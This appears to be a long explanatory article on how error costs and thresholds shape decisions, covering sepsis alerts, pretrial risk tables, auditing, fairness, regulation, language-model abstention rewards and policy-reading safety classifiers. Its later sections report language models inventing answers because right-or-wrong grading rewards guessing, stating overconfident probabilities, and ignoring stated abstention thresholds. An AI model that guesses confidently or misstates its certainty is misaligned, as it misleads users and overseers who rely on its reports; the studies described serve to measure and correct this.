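Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. MedCity News (2021) reported that each hospital can decide which score triggers an alert.

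Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the original model on patients at their own hospital, using a cut-off of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* adds that only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, or about seven false alarms for each case caught. MedCity News reported a concern that the alerts were distressing nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

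Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to cause more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A low threshold has that effect in any model, but this model already missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher threshold would have made it miss more. The main problem was that the model was bad at separating patients with sepsis from those without it, which no threshold could have corrected.

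Epic released a better model in 2022. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested it on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, before the hospitals showed its alerts to staff. They used the cut-off Epic had recommended for a first evaluation, 25 on a scale of 0 to 100. Hospitals then choose their own after local testing. Patients developed sepsis in 1,049 of the stays. The model caught 650 of these cases, missed 399 and raised false alarms in about 3,830 other stays.

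A doctor who took a score of 25 for a probability of 25% would infer that a missed case is 3 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the model's errors are as bad as about 5,030 false alarms, compared with 3,147 for having no alerts at all. The alerts are worth having only if a missed case is at least 5.9 times as bad as a false alarm, or more if staff would have noticed some of the cases anyway. But the score isn't a probability, as Tuttle and colleagues point out, so nobody can apply the threshold formula to it, and patients would learn almost nothing about a hospital's values from its published cut-off.

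The same cut-off also means different things in different hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the new model at four American health systems, each of which had adjusted it to its own past patients. They looked for the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients with sepsis | False alarms for each case caught |
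|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 6.7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 4.0 |

A cut-off of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems. If all four had adopted Epic's starting value, they would have made different trade-offs without anyone choosing to. By August 2025, organizations running 731 hospitals were using the new model, so a vendor's suggested number can affect many patients.

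These figures count each hospital stay once, but staff have to deal with every alert. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated every prediction separately, they found 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with 6 when they counted by stay. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case in the following 12 hours. A hospital that states a cost ratio has to specify whether a false alarm means one patient flagged needlessly or one needless alert.

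Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours reduced the AUC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. The muting rule affects who gets attention as much as the threshold does, and an outsider who knew only the threshold would miss that effect.

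### From a risk score to release conditions

American courts have a more open way of turning scores into decisions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), created by the Arnold Foundation, rates a defendant's likelihood of missing court and of being arrested again on separate scales from 1 to 6. It also flags some defendants as likely to commit violence. The PSA alone doesn't tell a judge whom to release or on what conditions. *Judging Risk*, a study of judges' decisions and attitudes, examines why officials so often fail to use such tools consistently. A judge who receives a 4 without guidance has to choose a threshold, and other judges may choose different ones.

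Many courts therefore pair the PSA with a table that matches scores to release conditions. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from an American initiative that helps courts use the PSA, recommends that a local team write the table. The team usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail staff and people who work with victims. APPR asks them to review the table regularly as they learn how defendants with each score behave. At first they have to guess, because nobody knows how often people with a given score in a new place will appear in court and avoid arrest. Where researchers developed the PSA, about 90% of people with the lowest scores did both.

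New Jersey publishes its table in full. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) sets out 12 steps for court staff. A score of 6 on either scale normally leads to a recommendation against release, as does a violence flag combined with a violent current charge. Lower scores lead to a recommendation for release with different levels of monitoring. Some charges then raise the monitoring by one level. For example, certain weapons charges would move a defendant from one phone call and one meeting a month to one of each every two weeks. Murder and several other charges lead to a recommendation against release whatever the score. The judge makes the final decision.

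Officials have revised this table several times. The New Jersey Attorney General (2017) wrote to the courts that April, passing on complaints from police and prosecutors. According to a later statement by the Attorney General, the letter sought more detention for gun crimes, for dangerous attempts to flee the police by car, and for any new crime committed on pretrial release, probation or parole. New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes* describes what the courts adopted after discussions that also included the public defender. The revised table recommended against release for thirteen weapons offences, and for a new charge against someone who already had charges pending from two earlier releases. An outsider can compare the request with the result and see that the prosecutors got only part of what they wanted.

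The announcement describes new recommendations but no change to how the score is calculated. Later revisions followed the same pattern. Grant (2022), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, updated the table after the legislature changed the law on gun offences, and the New Jersey Supreme Court (2024) issued an order on two new burglary offences that accompanied another update. The state's prosecutors also moved a threshold directly. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Directive 2016-6 v2.0* tells police when to presume that they should seek a complaint-warrant, which means taking the defendant to jail, instead of a summons. It lowered the threshold for that presumption from a score of 4 to 3. The change required no retraining, and anyone who reads the directive can see who became subject to arrest on a warrant.

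Other places use the same score differently. A county table from Utah Courts has its own rules for increasing supervision after violent offences. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises that a table should never include detention or financial conditions, which conflicts with New Jersey's table. APPR reasons that the law determines who is eligible for detention, and that the table should apply only after a judge has decided on release. The two can disagree about this because both have written down their rules.

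Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that these tables embody crucial moral judgments but escape public scrutiny, while debate concentrates on the risk scores. New Jersey's record partly supports this criticism. Its table is public, but officials and lawyers negotiated the changes, and neither defendants nor their families appear among the groups consulted.

The table also contains no cost ratio. NACDL's *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from the American association of criminal defence lawyers, reports that police rearrested between 8.6% and 11% of people with the violence flag for a violent crime within six months. A court that detained everyone with the flag would be treating one violent crime as at least 8 to 11 times as bad as one needless detention. New Jersey also requires a violent current charge, which may indicate a higher or lower risk, so its ratio could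 differ. Its officials could calculate the ratio from their data and print it beside the rule.

According to New Jersey Courts, the table depends primarily on the defendant's charges. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* warns that giving charges more weight than risk may limit how well these tools manage risk. A court may have good reason to do this, because a future homicide is worse than a future shoplifting. But the table can then apply different cost ratios to two defendants with equal scores, and readers can't tell whether officials thought the charge made a new crime more likely or more harmful.

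### What an auditor can work out

An auditor needs records of every case, including the ones the system didn't flag. If the clinic stores its probabilities, decisions and outcomes, she can first check calibration near the threshold. She then compares the ratio of error costs implied by the threshold with the ratio the clinic claims to use. Using the claimed ratio, she calculates whether the clinic's errors cost less than the errors from testing nobody or everybody. Finally, she recounts the errors at other thresholds. She can repeat these checks for different groups of patients.

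Suppose the clinic flags only its 100 patients at 31% and tests none of the 200 at 6% or the 700 at 1%. The auditor wants to know which cost ratios could justify these decisions. Her answer depends on what the clinic has kept:

| Records available | Cost ratios that fit the decisions |
|---|---|
| Flags and outcomes | 2.2 to 46 |
| Probabilities, flags and outcomes | 2.2 to 15.7 |
| The same records and a written threshold of 9.1% | 10 |

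With only flags and outcomes, she knows that the clinic found 31 ill patients and gave 69 needless tests, so its flags are better than testing nobody if a missed case is more than 2.2 times as bad as a needless test. Testing the other 900 patients would have found 19 more cases but added 881 needless tests, which would be worthwhile only if a missed case were more than 46 times as bad. With the probabilities, she can separate those 900 patients by risk and see that the clinic passed over a group in which 12 of 200 were ill, so it can't consider a missed case more than 15.7 times as bad. She would need the written threshold to narrow the range further. No amount of data on these patients would help, because nobody in the sample has a risk between 6% and 31%.

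If the clinic keeps only the yes-or-no outputs, the auditor also can't check calibration or find out what a 5% threshold would have done. Storing one extra number per patient, the predicted probability, would solve both problems.

Stored scores also make a cost-weighted model easier to audit. With a weight of 10, the clinic's model outputs 39% for patients of whom 6% turn out to be ill. The odds for those two percentages are 0.64 and 0.064, so the auditor can infer from their ratio that the weight was about 10, even if the developer never recorded it. In a restricted model, the ratio would vary from group to group and give her only a rough figure. The votes in a random forest like Philadelphia's or Durham's need not follow the formula. She also can't tell from the weighted model which patients another cost ratio would have separated, because she would need the training data to train a new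 model.

She also has to distinguish the system's recommendation from the final decision. If judges release half of the people a table marks for detention, the published threshold describes a policy that the court doesn't follow.

Some calculations don't need outcomes if the probabilities are calibrated. In *Setting the threshold for bail decisions*, Wheeler adds up the predicted risks of just under 3,000 defendants. If a court detained nobody, it could expect about 1,200 crimes. To keep the expected number below 200, it would have to detain the 1,500 people with a risk above 36%. That threshold implies that one crime is 1.8 times as bad as one needless detention. An official may find it easier to limit the number of crimes than to name a cost ratio, but the limit implies a ratio, which the auditor can calculate.

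### When nobody sees the outcome

A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime in the community, so the auditor never learns whether detaining him was a mistake. Suppose a court has 100 defendants with the highest score. It detains 60 and releases 40, and the police later rearrest 10 of the 40. The rearrest rate is 25%, which suggests that a court detaining people at this score considers a new crime at least 3 times as bad as a needless detention. But the judge may have released the 40 who seemed safest. If none of the 60 detained defendants would have committed crimes, the true rate for the group is 10% and the minimum ratio is 9. If all 60 would have, the rate is 70% and the minimum ratio is about 0.4. The records alone are consistent with any rate from 10% to 70%.

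Both designs have this problem, because cost weights and thresholds both depend on outcomes that could be observed only if past decisions allowed it. If courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, the auditor can narrow the range. Defendants whom lenient judges released but strict judges would have detained give her some evidence about those who were detained. The method doesn't help with defendants whom every judge would detain.

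Old outcomes also become misleading when a court changes its practice. Koepke and Robinson call forecasts based on earlier bail systems "zombie predictions" because they don't account for reforms that have since reduced risk. APPR cites research in which reminders improved court appearance by about 30% to 50%, and New Jersey now sends automatic reminders to everyone it releases. A score based on years without reminders would overestimate the chance of missing court. If a court kept its old threshold, it would restrict people at a lower true risk than it intended, and so act on a higher cost ratio than it had chosen.

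In hospitals, treatment decisions can obscure whether an alert was correct. Wong and colleagues count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counts as healthy, so a correct alert that staff ignored can look like a false alarm. An alert may also persuade a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new model was introduced, so this effect was probably small, but all four systems had already been using alerts from the old model. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing staff its alerts, which a hospital can do only before it starts relying on them.

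### Fairness through thresholds or training

A court or college may also care how its decisions affect different groups. In a 2018 paper, *Algorithmic Fairness*, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan argue that this concern should change the thresholds but not the predictor.

Suppose a college has 100 places and wants to give 20 of them to applicants from a disadvantaged group. To get the highest expected grades, it should admit the 20 applicants from that group with the highest predicted grades and the 80 with the highest predicted grades from everyone else. If it passed over a stronger applicant for a weaker one in the same group, swapping them would raise the expected grades without changing the number admitted from each group. The same is true if the college wants 10 or 30 from the disadvantaged group. It therefore needs the most accurate predictions available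 and a separate cut-off for each group. Altering the predictor can only make the ranking within a group worse.

The predictor should even use group membership if that makes it more accurate. A test score may predict grades differently for students who had less access to coaching, and a predictor that ignores this will rank some of them too low. In data on American students, the researchers found that a predictor that used race let a college admit more Black students at the same level of performance than one that ignored it.

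This argument is valid, but it makes three assumptions. The first is that the college cares only about how well its students do and how many come from each group. The second is that it is free to set different cut-offs, which American law may forbid, since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023. The third is that the predicted outcome means the same thing for each group. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted spending, which did not mean the same thing for each group.

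The remaining assumption is that the predictor is as good as possible. A restricted model has to make some errors, and the developer can influence which ones. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, advise developers to build special properties such as decision-making into their models, because these don't arise on their own.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, tested this approach on the patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had used. A model predicted how much each patient would benefit from extra care. An allocation rule then divided a limited budget between patients, giving priority to groups that would otherwise benefit least. Every version used the same allocation rule, so fairness always entered at the decision. Wang and Chen varied only the training of the predictor. The table shows how far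 each version's decisions fell short of those based on perfect predictions:

| Type of predictor | Trained for accuracy | Best version trained on decisions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.193 | 0.130 | 32.6% |
| Small neural network | 0.155 | 0.129 | 16.8% |
| Larger neural network | 0.139 | 0.129 | 7.2% |

Training on decisions helped a lot when the predictor was simple but only a little when it was flexible, which matches the results for error costs. The advantage also disappeared when the allocation rule put less emphasis on the patients who benefited least, because small prediction errors then mattered less. In a second, simulated problem, the gains with the larger network were no greater than the variation between training runs. The best version's results also look slightly better than they should because it was selected from several.

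Training on decisions alone led to worse decisions than training for accuracy (0.229) with the linear model, and more than doubled the squared error of the predictions with the larger network. Adding prediction accuracy to the training objective removed most of that damage without making the decisions worse. A developer with a simple model therefore has a reason not to follow the 2018 advice, but she should keep an accuracy term in the loss.

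Training can also aim to make predictions about equally accurate for each group, which no threshold can do. In the simulated problem, with large differences between two groups, adding this goal to ordinary training reduced the gap in accuracy from 0.228 to 0.142. Decisions became slightly worse, though by less than the variation between runs. The gap can shrink because predictions improve for the disadvantaged group or because they get worse for everyone else. The second is worth much less to the disadvantaged group, so an auditor should ask for the error in each group as well as the gap.

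Separate thresholds are easier to check. If a programme enrols one group at a risk of 9.1% and another at 7%, anyone can calculate that its cost ratios are 10 and about 13. That also makes the policy easier to challenge in court. A developer who builds the same preference into the training might avoid that challenge, but only because nobody can see the preference.

### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to prepare technical documentation for high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, courts and medicine. Under Annex IV, the company has to explain its main design choices and the reasons for them, what it designed the system to optimize, and any trade-offs it made in meeting the Act's technical requirements. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to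 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

A developer who weights missed cases tenfold would struggle to describe what her system optimizes without mentioning the weight. Annex IV therefore covers costs in the training loss fairly well. It covers a locally chosen threshold less well, because the company that supplies the system must write the documentation. A hospital that lowers the alert threshold from 25 to 14 doesn't have to write an Annex IV file explaining why. The documentation also goes to regulators, not to patients, and Annex IV doesn't explicitly require a cost ratio.

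The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and organizations that use the systems must normally store those logs for at least six months. That may be long enough to audit sepsis alerts, but it would be much too short for a model like Durham's, which predicted offences over the next two years, unless the police chose to keep the scores longer.

In the United States, manufacturers of most moderate-risk medical devices need a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The same rule applies to a new threshold and a retrained model. Raising a threshold from 5% to 10% may well need clearance, because it can cause many more missed cases. Retraining may not need it if the outputs hardly change.

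Since 2022, American law has also allowed manufacturers to get advance approval for a plan of future changes. The FDA expects the plan to describe each change, how the manufacturer will test it and what harm it could do. Changing a threshold has a practical advantage over retraining here, because the manufacturer can use stored scores to calculate the missed cases and false alarms at every threshold between 5% and 15% before the FDA approves the range. It can't do this for a model it hasn't trained yet, so it has to promise tests and limits on performance instead.

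The European rules have a similar effect. A change counts as a substantial modification, which can require a new assessment, only if the supplier didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the system's purpose. A supplier can therefore include a range of thresholds in its first assessment and let each hospital choose within it. A hospital that makes a substantial modification may become responsible for the supplier's legal duties. Neither system has lighter rules for thresholds, but under both, a manufacturer benefits if it can state in advance what each permitted setting will do.

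## Error costs in the training of language models

A chatbot asked a factual question can answer it or say that it doesn't know. A wrong answer is a false positive, and withholding an answer that would have been right is a false negative. Developers have the same two options as the clinic. They can train the model to give a calibrated probability that its answer is right and let users set a threshold, or they can build the costs of the two errors into the training. Many have set these costs unintentionally by scoring a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know".

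### From log loss to rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is the log loss on the word that came next. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so this stage favours accurate probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the trained model should be roughly calibrated. If a model gave too much probability to all the responses it treats as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training should make that adjustment in any model flexible enough to allow it.

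A language model's probabilities describe text, but a chatbot has to produce an answer. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a calibrated model spreads its probability over the whole year, so a program that draws a date from those probabilities will almost certainly get it wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Even if the probabilities are good, drawing an answer from them is a poor decision rule because it ignores the cost of a mistake.

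In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward may reflect which answers people prefer or whether an answer is correct. Neither reward is a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities. In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after this stage on multiple-choice questions. The original model was well calibrated, and its calibration was clearly worse afterward.

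Newer models show the same pattern. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied four families of small models whose developers had published each stage of training. In every family, training on people's preferences made the model more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed. After temperature scaling, a simple recalibration that divides the model's raw scores by a constant, the versions before and after preference training were about equally well calibrated.

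The confidence a model states in words can be much worse. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards only for correct answers, then prompted it to state its confidence. It answered 63% of the test questions correctly, and its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have the same error. The stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so recalibration couldn't have turned it into a useful probability.

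### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever the probability p of being right is above zero. A blind guess among four options has an expected score of 0.25. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine of them graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

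Judging models by accuracy alone can make the one with more errors look better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The o4-mini model answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

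A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × L, which is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L).

To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold t, the grader therefore sets the penalty at L = t / (1 − t). The table shows how this affects an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% |
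|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

This is the same threshold formula the clinic uses. A penalty of 3 means that a wrong answer is three times as bad as withholding a right one, so the cost ratio is 1/3. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that penalty would make answering worthwhile from 67%.

### Stating the threshold in the question

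Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the threshold and the penalty in the instructions, as some school exams do. If the penalty is unstated, a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. If it is stated, one model could in principle do well at every threshold, by answering more when the penalty is low and less when it is high. They call this behavioural calibration. It doesn't require the model to state a probability, and an outsider can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

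The 2026 paper tested how such instructions would affect the choice between models. It used four leading models of late 2025 and a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers each question twice, and the system withholds the answer if the two disagree. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives these average scores on 4,326 questions:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy with the check | Stated penalty of 1 | Stated penalty of 1, with the check |
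|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the check based on accuracy but adopt it based on the stated penalty. The models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose. But without the check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, so they would have done better by never answering.

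A stated penalty lets anyone who reads the test see how much a wrong answer counts against the model, but relying on it has real drawbacks. Users rarely put a confidence threshold in their questions, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so good results on such a test may not carry over to ordinary conversations. A single penalty also treats all wrong answers alike, although Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up load limit for a lift is worse than a made-up expansion of an acronym. The scheme also has no place for an answer such as "I would guess 1874", which can be more useful than a flat claim or a refusal.

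Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds in a test may be somewhat arbitrary, or even random. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a company that offers medical advice can't choose its threshold at random. It has to decide how bad a wrong answer is, and then make the model act on that decision.

### A fixed reward or an honest probability

A developer can build the penalty into the reward. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a model trained with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula above, a penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

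The training method generates several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose two of four answers are wrong and the other two are abstentions. With right-or-wrong rewards, all four score 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5, so abstaining becomes more likely and the wrong answers less likely. If two answers are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the three-way average is 0.25, so abstaining becomes less likely. The model can therefore learn to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right. In the *TruthRL* experiments, right-or-wrong rewards soon reduced abstention almost to zero, while the three-way reward preserved it.

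The drawback is that training fixes the 50% threshold. A legal service that wanted answers only above 90% would have to train the model again with a penalty of 9. Large penalties also risk making the model stop answering altogether. Moon cites 2026 work by Che, Yuan and colleagues in which this kind of training could collapse until the model always abstained.

Damani and colleagues instead trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence:

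reward if right = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward if wrong = −q²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model reports q = p, where it equals p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with an 80% chance has an expected reward of 0.64. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

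If log loss replaced the Brier score, an answer with an honestly stated confidence of 60% would have an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67, or −0.07. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model could raise its reward by being wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues proved that any bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem when suitably scaled, but log loss is unbounded.

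They trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table also shows average results on six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

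| Training | Correct, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Correct, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correct answers minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training the model to give calibrated confidence estimates reduced its accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. A user can set a confidence threshold, such as 50% or 90%, and change it at any time while using the same model. But on unfamiliar questions, the stated confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average, so a user who accepted only answers with confidence above 75% could get many that were much less reliable. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory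 answers.

On mathematics problems, the second model, trained only to judge the first one's answers, was as well calibrated as the model trained with the combined reward. It was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.67, but this approach requires running two large models. The combined reward also adds computation, because the model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty, which raised the average length of a response from 92 to 249 tokens (words or parts of words). Telling it to skip the analysis cut this to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09.

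These experiments used one small model family, but other researchers have adopted the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combination of correctness and Brier score, and also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning.

### Do models follow a changed threshold?

Another way to avoid a fixed threshold is to give the model a different one with each question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward that depends on the requested threshold t. The reward is 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for answering is p − t, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.15 and a wrong one gets −0.85.

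If users see an answer only when its stated confidence is above their threshold, the average of this reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Their method therefore trains for users with every possible threshold, while *TruthRL* trains only for users whose threshold is 50%.

A threshold in the instructions is useful only if the model acts on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models do this on mathematics and difficult science questions, with penalties stated in the prompt. As the penalties rose, the models kept answering almost every question, even when the best policy was to abstain on most of them.

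Moon tested the wording that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, on 500 short factual questions. In half of the tests, a further line told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often models abstained:

| Model | Rule only: 50% | 75% | 90% | With the extra line: 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 versions of small models | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
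| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

Abstention should rise with the threshold, but it hardly changed or fell. The extra line had a large effect, although it contained no information about the cost of a mistake. A tester who used only the 75% threshold could have seen abstention rise from 20% to 91% and concluded that the models had become properly cautious. Varying the threshold reveals the problem, as does comparing a model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds. A model that follows the rule can't decline a question at 50% and then answer it at 90%, but on up to 40% of questions, some models reversed their decisions in ways that no consistent use of the threshold could explain.

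Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The small models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but this ability didn't carry over to decisions about its own answers, where it had to supply the probability itself.

These models had 3 to 32 billion parameters. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds, so the failure may be partly due to size. But larger models don't necessarily follow the threshold they are given. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only below 10% confidence.

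An early version of that study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), also shows how to find the threshold a model actually uses. The researchers first measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions, then added an option to abstain. They fitted a curve relating abstention to confidence and question difficulty, and found the confidence at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. An auditor could use this method to infer error costs that nobody wrote down. If that confidence were 80%, the model would be acting as if a wrong answer were four times as bad as withholding a right one.

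The alternative is to use ordinary code, outside the model, to compare the model's confidence with the threshold. To measure that confidence, Moon asked each model in a separate conversation whether its answer was correct, then recalibrated the probability it gave to "true". The system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It scored clearly better than the "I abstain" instruction at 50% but had no clear advantage at 75%.

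The code always applies the threshold, but good decisions depend on accurate recalibration. When Moon recalibrated on one set of questions, TriviaQA, and applied the result to another, PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had refused every question. A company would need to recalibrate on labelled examples of the questions its own users ask.

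Training on stated thresholds gave mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 on about 2,300 questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a new threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. After training with four thresholds, it answered 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, so the share at least fell as the threshold rose. But when the prompt also asked for a reply of only a few words, the model answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold, so a user could override the company's threshold by asking for a short answer.

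Some evidence favours building the cost of errors into training. Moon, Mohamadi, Wang and Li found in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) that a single model responded only weakly to a stated penalty, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. A company with one stable and very costly kind of error might reasonably build that cost into training.

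### Classifiers that read a written policy

Companies that run chatbots and social platforms also use models to flag harmful content. Traditionally, they write a policy, have people label thousands of posts under it, and train a classifier on the labels. If a company changes its policy on, say, discussions of self-harm, it has to relabel posts and retrain the classifier.

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models as an alternative. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes the models, which have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters and read a policy together with the content before deciding how to label the content. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* points out that a team can therefore change the policy quickly, without training a new classifier. The models also write out their reasoning, which a moderator can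 read when someone appeals.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares the model's two versions by F1 score, which reflects both false positives and false negatives. On OpenAI's moderation data, both versions scored 82.9%, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 79.8%. On ToxicChat, a public set of conversations, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%, and gpt-5-thinking scored 81.0%. TechInformed reports that both versions also did better than gpt-5-thinking on an internal OpenAI test that applied several policies at once.

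OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than its gpt-oss-safeguard models, and that generating the models' reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects, for companies with too few labelled examples, and for uses where an explained decision matters more than speed. A large platform could run a small, fast classifier first and send only suspicious posts to the slower model. The first classifier's threshold would then determine which posts the slower model checked against the policy.

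A written policy makes one value judgment easy to read and change: what counts as harmful. The cost ratio is a separate judgment, and an F1 score can't show whether a model respects it. Suppose two classifiers check the same posts, 100 of which are harmful:

| | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10 | 30 | 81.8% |
| Classifier B | 28 | 4 | 81.8% |

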